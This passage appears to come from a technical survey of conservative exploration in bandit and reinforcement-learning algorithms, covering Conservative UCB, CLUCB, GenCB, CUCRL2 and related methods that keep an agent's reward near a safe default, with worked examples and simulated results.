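Each new stage can lose another $2L$, so DUET in effect receives a new seed whenever learning turns out to be harder than assumed. The number of stages grows only logarithmically. When the default plays three single actions equally, the total possible loss is 38 units after 10,000 rounds and 52 after a million. Müller and colleagues' agent would risk one unit in either case.

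In return, the same algorithm works in two kinds of environment without being told which it faces. Against an opponent, its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the costs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and a single bundle is best, its regret grows only as a power of $\log T$. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), by the same three researchers, had already combined these guarantees for agents that see what every option earned, such as investors who can look up every asset's return. That earlier algorithm places no condition on the default, and its baseline regret grows with $(\log T)^2$.

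With less information, even this weaker kind of protection requires a condition on the default. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that if the default never uses some arm and the agent's baseline regret is at most of order $\log T$, then in some environment the agent's regret against the best action is at least of order $T/\log T$. DUET's guarantees hold in expectation for any number of rounds fixed in advance, and do not limit the loss in a particular run. The computation can also be heavy, because while the default still has some weight, the learner updates a probability for every possible bundle, and 20 independent yes-or-no choices produce more than a million bundles.

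## Testing new options while protecting revenue: conservative bandits

The agents in the last section could lose only a fixed amount relative to their default, or one that grew very slowly. A business may be able to afford losses that grow with its revenue, as long as they stay a small share of it. Wu and colleagues give the example of Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a small payment for every click on its website. Its manager suspects that different content on the landing page would earn more. But Zonlex needs cash to operate, so its total revenue must never be more than 10% below what the usual content would have earned. Ordinary bandit algorithms could break this limit because they try every option many times at the start.

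In bandit terms, the usual content is the default arm, with a known average reward of $\mu_0$ per round, and $\alpha$ is the share of that reward the company can afford to lose. As before, the budget is the sum of the average rewards of the arms played in each round so far, minus $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ per round. Zonlex stays within its limit as long as the budget never drops below zero.

### One trial for every nine default rounds

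If $\mu_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the company must average at least 0.45 per round, so each round on the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45. Nine default rounds therefore add enough to cover one trial.

One trial in ten rounds matches a common form of A/B test, which shows new content to 10% of visitors. An A/B test keeps that share fixed, but under the account it can rise, because the agent can play an arm without limit once it is sure that the arm yields at least 0.45.

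After the first nine default rounds, the budget of 0.45 is all allowance and the surplus is zero. If the trial then pays nothing, the company is 0.5 units behind the default. It has a surplus in the strict sense only after it finds a better arm and plays it long enough to make up for the failed trials. An arm that pays 0.6 needs five rounds to make up for one trial that paid nothing.

Without the allowance, the agent could never start testing new options, like the surplus-only agent in rock-paper-scissors. A very small allowance is nearly as restrictive. If $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of rounds, the allowances for the whole match add up to $\mu_0$, which here covers the loss from only one trial that earns nothing.

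### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues built their algorithm on UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard method for bandit problems. UCB estimates each arm's average reward, adds a margin for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest total, so it chooses arms that either look good or have had few trials. Conservative UCB adds a budget check. In each round $t$ it takes four steps.

1. For each alternative arm $i$, compute the average reward so far and a margin $\sqrt{\psi/T_i}$, where $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has played the arm and $\psi$ is a factor that grows very slowly. The average plus the margin is the upper bound. The average minus the margin is the lower bound $\lambda_i(t)$, or zero if the result is negative. For the default, both bounds equal $\mu_0$.
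2. Propose the arm $J_t$ with the highest upper bound.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after playing $J_t$, where $I_s$ is the arm played in round $s$:

$$\xi_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}(t)+\lambda_{J_t}(t)-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 t.$$

4. If $\xi_t\ge 0$, play $J_t$. Otherwise play the default.

The agent needs step 3 because it doesn't know the true averages of the other arms, and so doesn't know its true budget. It values each past play at the current lower bound for the arm it played. As evidence about an arm accumulates, the value assigned to its earlier plays rises too.

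At first this estimate is very cautious. Suppose there are four alternatives and the agent accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that some interval is wrong. Under the tighter of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for $\psi$, an arm that has averaged 0.6 has a lower bound of zero until the agent has played it about 48 times, and the bound reaches 0.45 only after about 790 plays. Until then the agent counts each play as a loss, even though the arm earns more than the default, and has to make up that loss with default rounds.

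If the default's average is unknown, the agent estimates it in the same way, then uses the upper bound of that estimate to calculate how much it must earn. This makes the test stricter but barely changes the guarantee.

### Saving first and exploring later

Zonlex could instead play the default until it has saved enough surplus to cover UCB's worst-case regret over the rest of its five-year plan, then run UCB with no further checks. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. With $K$ alternatives and $n$ rounds, that regret is about $\sqrt{Kn}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Saving that much at $\alpha\mu_0$ per round takes $\sqrt{Kn}/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds.

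The table compares the resulting orders of worst-case regret for four alternatives, $\mu_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, again without constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | UCB without a limit | BudgetFirst | Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 2,080 |

BudgetFirst multiplies UCB's regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 here. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 80, that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

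The comparison is unfair to saving first, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. BudgetFirst sets aside enough to cover UCB's regret over the entire match, but UCB also earns rewards while it explores. Say that a learner's regret after $m$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt m$, and that the default pays $\Delta_0$ less than the best arm. The learner then falls short of the required total by at most

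$$C\sqrt m-(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\,m\ \le\ \frac{C^2}{4(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

The square root is larger at first, but the second term eventually overtakes it. With $C=\sqrt K=2$ and $\Delta_0=0.1$, the shortfall peaks at 6.7 units after 44 rounds of exploring. About 133 default rounds are enough to cover it, however long the match. Including constants and logarithms would raise both the shortfall and the number of default rounds needed, but would not make the required saving grow like $\sqrt n$.

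Saving first is therefore close to the best possible method when the company knows $\Delta_0$. It usually doesn't, since that would mean knowing how good the best alternative is. It could still be safe by assuming that $\Delta_0$ is zero, but in the example this would triple the waiting time to 400 rounds.

Yang and colleagues also designed LCBCE, a version for when the gap is unknown. It works with any learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt n$ and that can supply good lower bounds on the rewards of the policies it has used. LCBCE lets the learner act only when allowances from past default rounds cover the learner's estimated shortfall. The text describes this test correctly, but the printed pseudocode reverses the comparison, so an agent that followed it literally would start on the default and never leave.

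This kind of wrapper doesn't suit every problem. Hu and colleagues, who designed the DUET algorithm described in the last section, warn that their setting has a different constraint and different feedback, so anyone applying a wrapper there would first have to check that its assumptions hold.

### What the limit costs

As long as all the confidence intervals contain the true averages, the estimate $\xi_t$ is never higher than the true budget, so Conservative UCB never makes a play that would break the limit. The intervals all hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$.

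To bound the regret, Wu and colleagues count the default rounds. In the last round in which the agent used the default, the budget test must have failed. The allowances it had collected by then were therefore smaller than the costs it had recorded for the other arms, plus at most one unit. An arm played $T_i$ times adds at most

$$T_i\bigl((1-\alpha)\mu_0-\mu_i\bigr)+\sqrt{L\,T_i}$$

to those costs, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the arm's true shortfall and the second comes from uncertainty.

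If an arm is bad, UCB stops choosing it after about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ plays, where $\Delta_i$ is its gap to the best arm. If an arm is good, its first term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. Each arm's total is therefore limited, and the number of default rounds is at most of order $KL/(\alpha\mu_0\Delta_0)$. Each of those rounds loses $\Delta_0$ compared with the best arm, so the total regret is of order

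$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The extra loss can be much smaller when the default is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the agent discards the alternatives quickly and loses little in the rounds when it plays the default.

No algorithm can avoid the extra term in general. Wu and colleagues proved that any method meeting the limit has an expected regret of at least about $K/(51\alpha\mu_0)$ in some environment. As in Lattimore's result in the last section, the limit may not allow enough trials to tell a slightly worse arm from a slightly better one. The lower bound holds even if the agent has to meet the limit only in the final round.

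Yang and colleagues refined this result to

$$\frac{A\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)},$$

where $A$ is the number of arms, and showed that LCBCE matches it up to logarithms. In the running example, a default that is 0.1 below the best arm brings the extra cost to two thirds of $A/(\alpha\mu_0)$. If the default is only 0.01 below, the cost falls to a sixth.

Rewards may also change in ways that make confidence intervals invalid, for instance if an adversary sets them. For this case, Wu and colleagues use the rewards the agent has actually received. The agent assumes that its next trial will yield no reward, and explores only if its total reward would still meet the limit. This keeps it within the limit, but the extra regret rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 20 times larger in the example even before counting the additional logarithm. Wu and colleagues left open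 whether a better algorithm or a better proof could lower it.

The simulations of Conservative UCB used five arms. The default paid 0.5 on average, one alternative paid 0.6 and the other three paid 0.4. Each result was an average of about 4,000 runs. In runs of 10,000 rounds, regret was higher when the limit was stricter. With $\alpha=0.1$, Conservative UCB did almost as well as ordinary UCB when the runs were longer. Having to estimate the default's average made relatively little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm by Lattimore that aims to meet the limit only at the end, had very low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds.

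The regret bound is too loose to be very informative for a match of this length. With these five arms and $\alpha=0.1$, the explicit version of the bound is about 6,500 units after 10,000 rounds, while an agent that always chose the default would have a regret of 1,000.

### Options with shared features

A website can show different content to different visitors, and what it learns about one advertisement may apply to similar ones. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extended the rule to this setting. They describe each option by $d$ numerical features, which can depend on the visitor. In their model, an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every option.

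Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weight vectors consistent with the data. It proposes the option with the highest reward under the most favorable vector in the set. It then adds up the features of its past exploratory choices and the proposed one, and finds the lowest total reward that any single vector in the set would give them. If this total plus the known reward from playing the default meets the limit, CLUCB plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the default.

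Using a single set of weights for the whole sum makes the test less strict. Consider two advertisements with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first weight is 0.5 and the second is somewhere between −0.3 and 0.3. Each advertisement might pay as little as 0.2, so separate lower bounds would total 0.4. But the second weight cancels when the two payments are added, so together they always pay 1.0. If the default pays 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$, two rounds require a total of 0.9, and the pair passes without any savings.

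Caution again adds a fixed amount to the regret, here of order

$$\frac{d^2\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}$$

apart from logarithms. The 2016 version of the paper seems to have lost one factor of $\alpha\mu_0$ from the denominator of the bound on default rounds, which makes the bound look better for small $\alpha$ than the proof supports. The lower bound by Yang and colleagues has the same order as the corrected result, so CLUCB is close to optimal in the worst case.

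### Why the agents were too cautious

In practice, Conservative UCB and CLUCB still play the default for a long time. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. In that simulation, most of the extra regret came from underestimating the budget, and very little came from the limit itself. In the five-arm example, playing an arm with a reward of 0.4 uses only 0.05 of the budget, which one default round covers, but the agent initially counts it as 0.45.

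Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. The first is to estimate past earnings from the total reward the agent has received, minus a single margin for luck. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each arm. With ten arms played equally often, these margins add up to about three times the single one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their agent still uses a lower bound for the arm it is about to try.

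The other change applies when the proposed arm fails the test. Conservative UCB then plays the default, even though another arm might pass and be informative. The new algorithm instead plays the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass, as long as that bound is above the default's average. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the arm with the highest lower bound, which builds the budget faster but gives the agent less information.

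Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten arms, a million rounds and $\alpha=0.05$, using the fourth-best arm as the default. They reported the problem in which their method had the smallest advantage. Even there, the new estimate of earnings reduced Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the new way of choosing arms reduced it by 12%, and the two together reduced it by more than 51%. But in a problem with 30 arms and 100 features, the new way of choosing arms accounted for nearly all of a 38% reduction in regret.

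Neither change improves the order of the worst-case bound, which was already nearly optimal for ordinary bandits. Garcelon and colleagues also couldn't prove that the new estimate is always tighter.

An agent can also be too cautious when it has to estimate the default's reward. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, gives an example in which a new option and the default pay the same unknown amount, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and $\alpha=0.1$. An agent that compares the lowest value for the new option with 90% of the highest value for the default gets $0.4-0.54=-0.14$, and rejects an option that is exactly as good as the default. If it estimates the difference directly, it gets 10% of the unknown amount, so the option adds at least 0.04 to the budget.

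Cheng's method therefore puts a lower bound on the difference between an option and the required share of the default. A "refresh" version also recalculates the value of all past choices as the data improve, and keeps the old value if the new one is lower. The ledger records the seed, which Cheng calls a reserve, separately from the credit that the data support. A larger seed can postpone when an overly strict test blocks exploration, but it doesn't correct the test.

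Cheng simulated 200 rounds, each with 32 new options, using $\alpha=0.05$ and no seed. The agent began with 20 past observations, either of varied options or of the default alone. The table shows the share of rounds spent on the default and, in brackets, the average reward as a multiple of the default's.

| Method | Varied past data | Past data from the default only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% (1.008) | 94.1% (1.001) |
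| Estimated difference | 19.4% (1.056) | 91.8% (1.001) |
| Estimated difference with refresh | 0.5% (1.061) | 12.1% (1.019) |
| No limit | 0.0% (1.061) | 0.0% (1.027) |

With varied data, the refresh version did about as well as an agent with no limit. With data from the default alone, estimating the difference hardly helped by itself, because the agent knew little about the other options and its early pessimistic estimates stayed in the account until it could revise them. None of the protected agents broke the limit in expected reward, whereas the unprotected one did so in 16.4% of the runs that started with data from the default alone. The simulated rewards followed the linear model the method assumes, so the results don't show how it would perform if that model were wrong.

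### How often to enforce the limit

A manager may review revenue every few days instead of after every visitor. Garcelon and colleagues therefore studied a limit that applies only at checkpoints, $T$ rounds apart. Between checkpoints, the agent can run a deficit as long as playing the default until the next checkpoint would build up enough allowance to cover it.

This gives the agent much more freedom at the start. In the running example with a checkpoint after 1,000 rounds, it could make 100 worthless trials in a row, then play the default for 900 rounds and reach the checkpoint with 450 units, exactly 90% of the default's 500. An agent under the continuous limit can't make its first trial until round 10. When checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra regret disappears from the theoretical bound. But Zonlex needs cash throughout, so it couldn't use this version unless it had money to cover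 the gap. If checkpoints can come at any time without warning, the agent has to follow the original rule.

Some problems need a stricter limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the default's, so surplus from earlier rounds can't make up for a risky trial. In the running example, the agent could never try an arm whose expected reward might be below 0.45. It can still learn if its options form a continuous range, because a small enough change from the default action can lower the reward only slightly.

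*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same limit to a network of agents that choose one action together, though each observes only its own reward. The limit is on the network's average reward, so a permitted action could leave one agent with far less than the default would have given it, if the others gain enough.

### Protecting the money actually received

The limits on expected reward leave two risks. The confidence intervals may be wrong, with probability $\delta$, and actual revenue may fall below its expected value by chance. A start-up that must repay a debt may be unable to accept either risk. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the reward actually received to stay above $1-\alpha$ times the default's total, with certainty.

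Their algorithm, GenCB, uses the same test that Wu and colleagues used against an adversary. The test adds up the agent's rewards so far and counts the next trial as zero. If the total would still meet the limit, any standard bandit algorithm can choose the arm. Otherwise the agent plays the default. The proof uses no probability, because rewards are never negative and the default's reward is fixed and known.

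In the poker section, an agent that staked its lucky winnings lost money on average, because its default could also lose through bad luck. The fixed payment removes this problem, so a GenCB agent can use lucky gains for exploration without any run of bad luck taking its total below the limit.

The stricter guarantee can also make the agent less cautious, because it uses the exact total of its past rewards instead of a lower bound. Du and colleagues ran simulations with up to 144 arms in which the default's reward was 0.7 and the alternatives' average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. GenCB used the default less than Conservative UCB and had lower regret. The researchers also proved that GenCB's expected regret from caution stays below a constant regardless of the number of rounds, while the corresponding bound for Conservative UCB grows with the logarithm of that number.

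GenCB needs a default that pays a fixed, known amount, like a bank deposit. Du and colleagues can relax this assumption to allow a payment that varies within a known range above zero, but the agent can't estimate the default's average as it goes along, because the estimate could be wrong. GenCB would be a poor fit for a website whose daily revenue varies widely.

For investors who also care about how much their returns fluctuate, Du and colleagues replace the average reward with a score that subtracts the variance. Switching between arms with different averages adds variance, so a default round can build the budget only if its allowance is large enough to cover the extra variance. They require $\alpha$ times the default's score to be above 2.

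### When users compare options

Many systems learn by asking users which of two items they prefer, a kind of feedback that developers also use to fine-tune language models. These answers don't show how good either item is in absolute terms, because they would stay the same if every item improved by the same amount. An agent using CLUCB's test might therefore never become certain of its total reward, however much data it collected. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) proved in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that the agent's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

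Each item's score is its probability of beating the best one available. The best item scores exactly 1/2, so the agent has a fixed reference point for its account and doesn't need to estimate absolute quality. In each round the agent shows two items, and only the better one counts towards the limit.

Suppose the default's score is 0.4 and $\alpha=0.1$, so the agent needs an average of 0.36. A round that includes the default adds at least 0.04 to the budget. If the agent can show that the average utility of the pair it wants to try is at most $c$ below the best item's utility, trying that pair adds at least $0.5-c/4-0.36$. This is positive when $c$ is below 0.56, so the agent can then try the pair even with an empty budget.

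When the agent has to use the default, it pairs it with another item that might still be the best, choosing the one whose comparison with the default is most uncertain. The default protects the score, and the comparison provides new data. The agent would learn nothing from comparing the default with itself, because the user would choose at random. In ordinary conservative bandits, by contrast, the agent learns almost nothing about the alternatives from a round on a well-known default.

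In simulations, Deb and colleagues' two algorithms met the limit in every round, while versions that did not enforce it broke it early on in nearly all settings. The limit is weaker than it may sound, since a user could still see one good item and one poor one every time.

### Tests on real data

Garcelon and colleagues also ran a test on recorded user data, which is more realistic than using invented averages. The data came from the Jester collection, which contains ratings of 100 jokes by 73,421 people. They took 40 jokes that 19,181 of these people had all rated, and treated a randomly chosen person as a new user whose taste the agent had to learn. The default was the user's tenth-best joke, and the agent could lose only 1% relative to it. Over 100,000 rounds, the improved algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret. The preferences came from real ratings, but the experimenters generated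 the noise in each response, and 100,000 rounds is far more than a real user would complete.

In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) extended the rule to rewards that aren't a weighted sum of features, which is closer to how modern recommendation systems predict clicks. Their limit applies to costs, which may be at most $1+\alpha$ times the default's. On real-world data, their algorithms significantly outperformed the existing conservative method and kept the guarantee. Cheng tested the method for uncertain defaults only in simulations, and notes that the results don't establish how it would perform on live retail traffic. The experiments with the two algorithms for user comparisons also used synthetic data.

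## Exploration in reinforcement learning, where a bad step can last

Reinforcement learning deals with problems where each action affects what the agent can do next. A robot that drives into a ditch can't simply resume its usual route, whereas a website that shows one visitor a poor advertisement can show the next visitor the usual one, with no further harm from the mistake.

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and chooses an action. The state and action determine the average reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies how to act in every state, so the safe default is a policy instead of a single arm. In episodic problems, the agent returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps. In others, it continues from its current state.

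In a bandit problem, every round spent on the default adds its allowance to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues point out that this can fail in an MDP, because exploration may leave the agent in a state that the default would never have reached and where even the default earns very little.

### A trap in three states

Suppose a delivery robot can be on the Road, in the Mud or in the Ditch. On the Road, its default route earns 1 unit per step and keeps it on the Road. The robot wrongly suspects that a shortcut would be faster. The shortcut earns nothing and leads to the Mud or the Ditch. From the Mud, the robot returns to the Road after one step that earns nothing. In the Ditch, it earns nothing and no action gets it out.

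With $\alpha=0.1$, the robot must average at least 0.9 units per step. After 100 steps on the default, it has a budget of 10 units and tries the shortcut.

| Shortcut leads to | Budget after the shortcut | 1 step later | 6 steps later | 11 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 9.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Ditch | 9.1 | 8.2 | 3.7 | −0.8 |

The budget could absorb the shortcut's immediate loss of 0.9 eleven times, so a bandit test like the one in Conservative UCB would allow it. But in the Ditch, the agent loses another 0.9 on every later step, and returning to the default doesn't stop the loss.

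Saving for longer only delays the point at which the budget runs out. After $n$ steps on the default, the Ditch uses up the budget in about $n/9$ steps, so a million steps of saving cover about 111,000 steps in the Ditch. If the robot will stop running after a known number of steps, the budget can cover the Ditch only in the last tenth of those steps, when a better route would be least useful.

### What to compare with the default

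Garcelon and colleagues considered four ways to state the limit for an agent that never resets. One compares the long-run average rewards of the policies the agent has used, but a policy with a good long-run average may earn little while the agent is running it. A second compares the rewards received, which is too strict because even the best policy can fall short through bad luck. A third averages over everything the learning algorithm might have done, which is impractical because the agent has data from only one run.

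They chose to fix the sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$ that the agent has used and ask what that sequence would earn on average from the original starting state $s_1$. With $\pi_b$ as the default, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Bigr]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1,\pi_b\Bigr].$$

This includes the lasting effects of exploration, but only on average. If the shortcut leads to the Ditch 5% of the time and to the Mud otherwise, taking it once lowers the robot's long-run expected reward by 5%. Taking it twice lowers that reward by 9.75%, which is still within the limit. A robot with enough saved to cover the delays could therefore accept a nearly 10% chance of being stuck forever.

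### Testing a policy before running it

CUCRL2, an algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues, adds a budget check to UCRL2. UCRL2 is a standard method that picks the policy with the highest long-run average reward under the most favorable model the data allow. CUCRL2 chooses a policy at the start of each block of steps and runs it for the whole block.

1. It computes confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability. Together these define a set of plausible models.
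2. It finds the lowest long-run average reward, $g$, that the proposed policy could have in any of these models.
3. It computes the policy's span, $h$, which limits how much an unfavorable starting state can reduce the total. The policy's expected reward over $T$ steps is then at least $Tg-h$, apart from a small computational error.
4. It combines this figure with similar bounds for the earlier blocks. If the total meets the limit, it runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the default.

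The agent doesn't know how long a block will last. CUCRL2 limits each block to at most one step longer than the previous one, so the test can allow for the longest possible block.

The span also explains why the default refills the budget slowly. In Garcelon and colleagues' main experiment, the default earned an average of 0.565 per step and had a span of 0.651. With $\alpha=0.1$, a block of $T$ default steps adds $0.0565\,T-0.651$ to the estimated budget, so a block shorter than 12 steps reduces it. The printed test omits the allowances from past blocks, though the proof includes them. An agent that followed the printed test literally would never leave the default.

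CUCRL2's regret is of order $\sqrt T$, like UCRL2's. However, the number of steps in which it follows the default can also grow like $\sqrt T$, while in bandits this number grows at most logarithmically.

The guarantee assumes that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. UCRL2 needs only that, for any two states, some policy can get from one to the other. CUCRL2's bound also depends on the longest average time that any policy takes between two states, because a cautious estimate has to allow for slow recoveries. In the robot's case that time is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether ergodicity is necessary. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a weaker condition, that agents can escape from every state, under which they can still learn the best policy quickly. The Ditch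 fails that condition too.

In the experiment, a manager with room for six items decided each month how many to order, and the default restocked to four. The best policy earned 0.603 a month, and the default earned about 6% less. Over 70,000 months and 100 runs, CUCRL2 at first fell as far short of the best policy as the default did, then gradually came to behave like UCRL2. A larger $\alpha$ shortened this cautious phase. In the first 15,000 months, CUCRL2 never broke the limit, while UCRL2 often did, especially when the limit was tight.

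Mistakes in this problem are easy to recover from, because a bad order affects the stock only for a while. The timescale is also long, since 70,000 months is more than 5,800 years. The agent in the experiment re-evaluated its past policies as it collected data, which works better in practice, but the regret proof doesn't cover it.

### When every episode starts afresh

Resets make the problem much more like a bandit. The agent runs one policy per episode, and the policy's expected total reward corresponds to an arm's average reward. Suppose someone pulls the robot out of the Ditch after every 20 steps. Then, as in the website example, nine default episodes build up enough surplus for one that earns nothing.

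Garcelon and colleagues proved that in this setting the number of default episodes grows only logarithmically. Yang and colleagues then proved a bound with less extra regret, by a factor of about $SH^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps per episode. With five states and ten steps, the factor is 500. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on their bound in general, except by logarithmic factors.

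But if each episode is a patient, this account lets an agent give nine patients the standard treatment and then try almost anything on the tenth.

### A limit within each patient's treatment

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every episode its own allowance, $\eta$, which the agent can't carry over. They also charge each action for its later effects. Let $V(s)$ be what the default would earn from state $s$ until the end of the episode, and $Q(s,a)$ what the agent would earn by taking action $a$ and then following the default. After every step $t$, the agent must satisfy

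$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\{V(s_\tau)-Q(s_\tau,a_\tau),\,0\}\ \le\ \eta.$$

In a 20-step episode, a robot would lose 20 units if it took a shortcut that always led straight to the Ditch on the first step, and only 1 if it did so on the last. Later gains don't offset losses in the running total, so if one treatment decision sets a patient back 3 units and the next gains 5, the total is still 3.

The default also improves over time. After each episode, the agent computes a new cautious policy from all its data and measures later departures against that policy. Once it has found a good treatment, it can no longer compare itself with the weak policy it started with.

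The algorithm explores until its estimate of the running total exceeds $\eta/2$, then follows the default. Xu and colleagues assume that no single action can add more than $\eta/2$ to the total, so the last exploratory step can't take the true total above $\eta$. The estimate tends to be too high, so the agent usually stops exploring earlier than necessary.

An agent that always explores at the start of an episode and stops early may also never try anything new in states that come up only later. To avoid this, an agent that stops exploring after four steps of a ten-step episode follows the default in later episodes until it happens to reach the state where it stopped. It then resumes exploring from there with a fresh allowance, and continues this way until it has collected ten exploratory steps. Together, these steps are statistically equivalent to one full episode of UCBVI, a standard exploration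 method.

This works only if the agent keeps getting back to the states where it stopped. Xu and colleagues assume that, under every policy, the agent gets from any state to any other in at most half an episode on average. Real sepsis violates this assumption because no treatment can reverse death. A fatal dose would also violate the assumption that the accumulated surplus can cover the loss from any single action.

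In theory, the regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes, and Xu and colleagues call the extra regret from caution negligible. But the constant in their bound is large. With five states, five actions, ten steps per episode, $\eta=2$ and a few thousand episodes, the extra term is about 1,500 times the standard one, and that ratio barely falls as the number of episodes grows. This is an upper bound, so the actual extra regret may be much lower.

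### Simulated sepsis and HIV treatment

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated medical problems. The first used MIMIC-III, a set of patient records, to model the treatment of sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Each episode represented one patient. The method learned about as fast as UCBVI and Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, and a larger allowance brought its regret closer to theirs. It stayed within the limit for most patients, while the other two broke it significantly more often. The results are averages over as few as four runs.

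The HIV problem was harder because a patient's condition varied continuously, so the agent almost never returned to exactly the same state. Instead, it resumed exploring when it came close enough to that state, and it used neural networks to estimate the values. Neither change is supported by a proof. The table shows the highest return each method reached over 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Highest return (millions) |
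|---|---|
| Allowance of 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Allowance of 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Allowance of 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Cautious policy only | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The method broke the limit much less often than ordinary Q-learning, which is the clearest result in its favor. The evidence that exploration improved treatment is weaker. The best of the three allowances beat the cautious policy by 2.4%, one did slightly worse, and a larger allowance didn't consistently help.

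### Near-default rewards in every episode

Li and colleagues also don't let the agent carry surplus from one episode to the next, but they constrain only the expected total reward of each episode. Every policy the agent runs must have a value of at least $\gamma$, which is $\kappa$ less than the default's value. A bad step is acceptable if later steps are expected to make up for it.

The StepMix algorithm builds a series of policies that each follow the default for a different number of steps, then switch to an exploratory policy. It computes a lower bound on the value of each policy and picks the one with the fewest default steps whose bound meets the threshold. Early in training, the agent therefore explores only near the end of an episode, when a mistake can affect the fewest later steps.

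StepMix then uses up the remaining margin by mixing two neighboring policies. Suppose the threshold is 2.2, and following the default for two steps guarantees 2.3 while following it for one guarantees 2.1. The agent can guarantee exactly 2.2 by following the default on the first step, flipping a fair coin to choose between the default and the exploratory policy on the second, and exploring after that.

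A variant, EpsMix, chooses at random between the default and the exploratory policy at the start of each episode, then runs that policy throughout. The average over this random choice meets the threshold, but an individual episode may not. If the default guarantees 2.6 and the exploratory policy 1.8, half the episodes could be worth as little as 1.8. In medicine, this would again balance one patient's risk against another's safe treatment. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also chooses at random between baseline and exploratory episodes while searching for a better baseline.

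The next table compares the performance lost to each limit, leaving out constants and logarithms. $A$ is the number of actions, $N$ the number of episodes and $\Delta_0$ the gap between the default and the best policy. In Yang and colleagues' paper, $\kappa$ is the allowance per episode.

| Work | What must stay near the default | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Total over all episodes so far | $\dfrac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}$ |
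| Li and colleagues | Expected total of each episode | $H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}+\dfrac{S}{\kappa}\right)$ |
| Xu and colleagues | Running total of costs within each episode | $\dfrac{H^3S}{\eta}\sqrt{AHN}$ |

With five states, $\Delta_0=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.1$, Li and colleagues' extra term is nine times as large as Yang and colleagues'. Li and colleagues call the difference a small constant factor, but the factor grows as the permitted shortfall shrinks. Still, their extra regret stays nearly fixed as episodes accumulate, whereas Xu and colleagues' grows with $\sqrt N$.

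Li and colleagues ran experiments on random problems with four or five states and three steps per episode. StepMix and EpsMix met the threshold throughout and approached the best policy, while an unrestricted method fell below the threshold in early episodes. They also tested two earlier algorithms for episode-by-episode limits. DOPE left the default sooner but had much higher regret, while OptPess-LP stayed on the default for the entire experiment. StepMix also worked when it had to learn its default from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes.

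### Keeping enough for the way back

More recent work often separates safety from reward by giving the agent a cost limit, so that high reward can't make up for damage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that sets a cost limit $d$ for each episode. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the default to the end of the episode. It takes the action only if the sum is below $d$.

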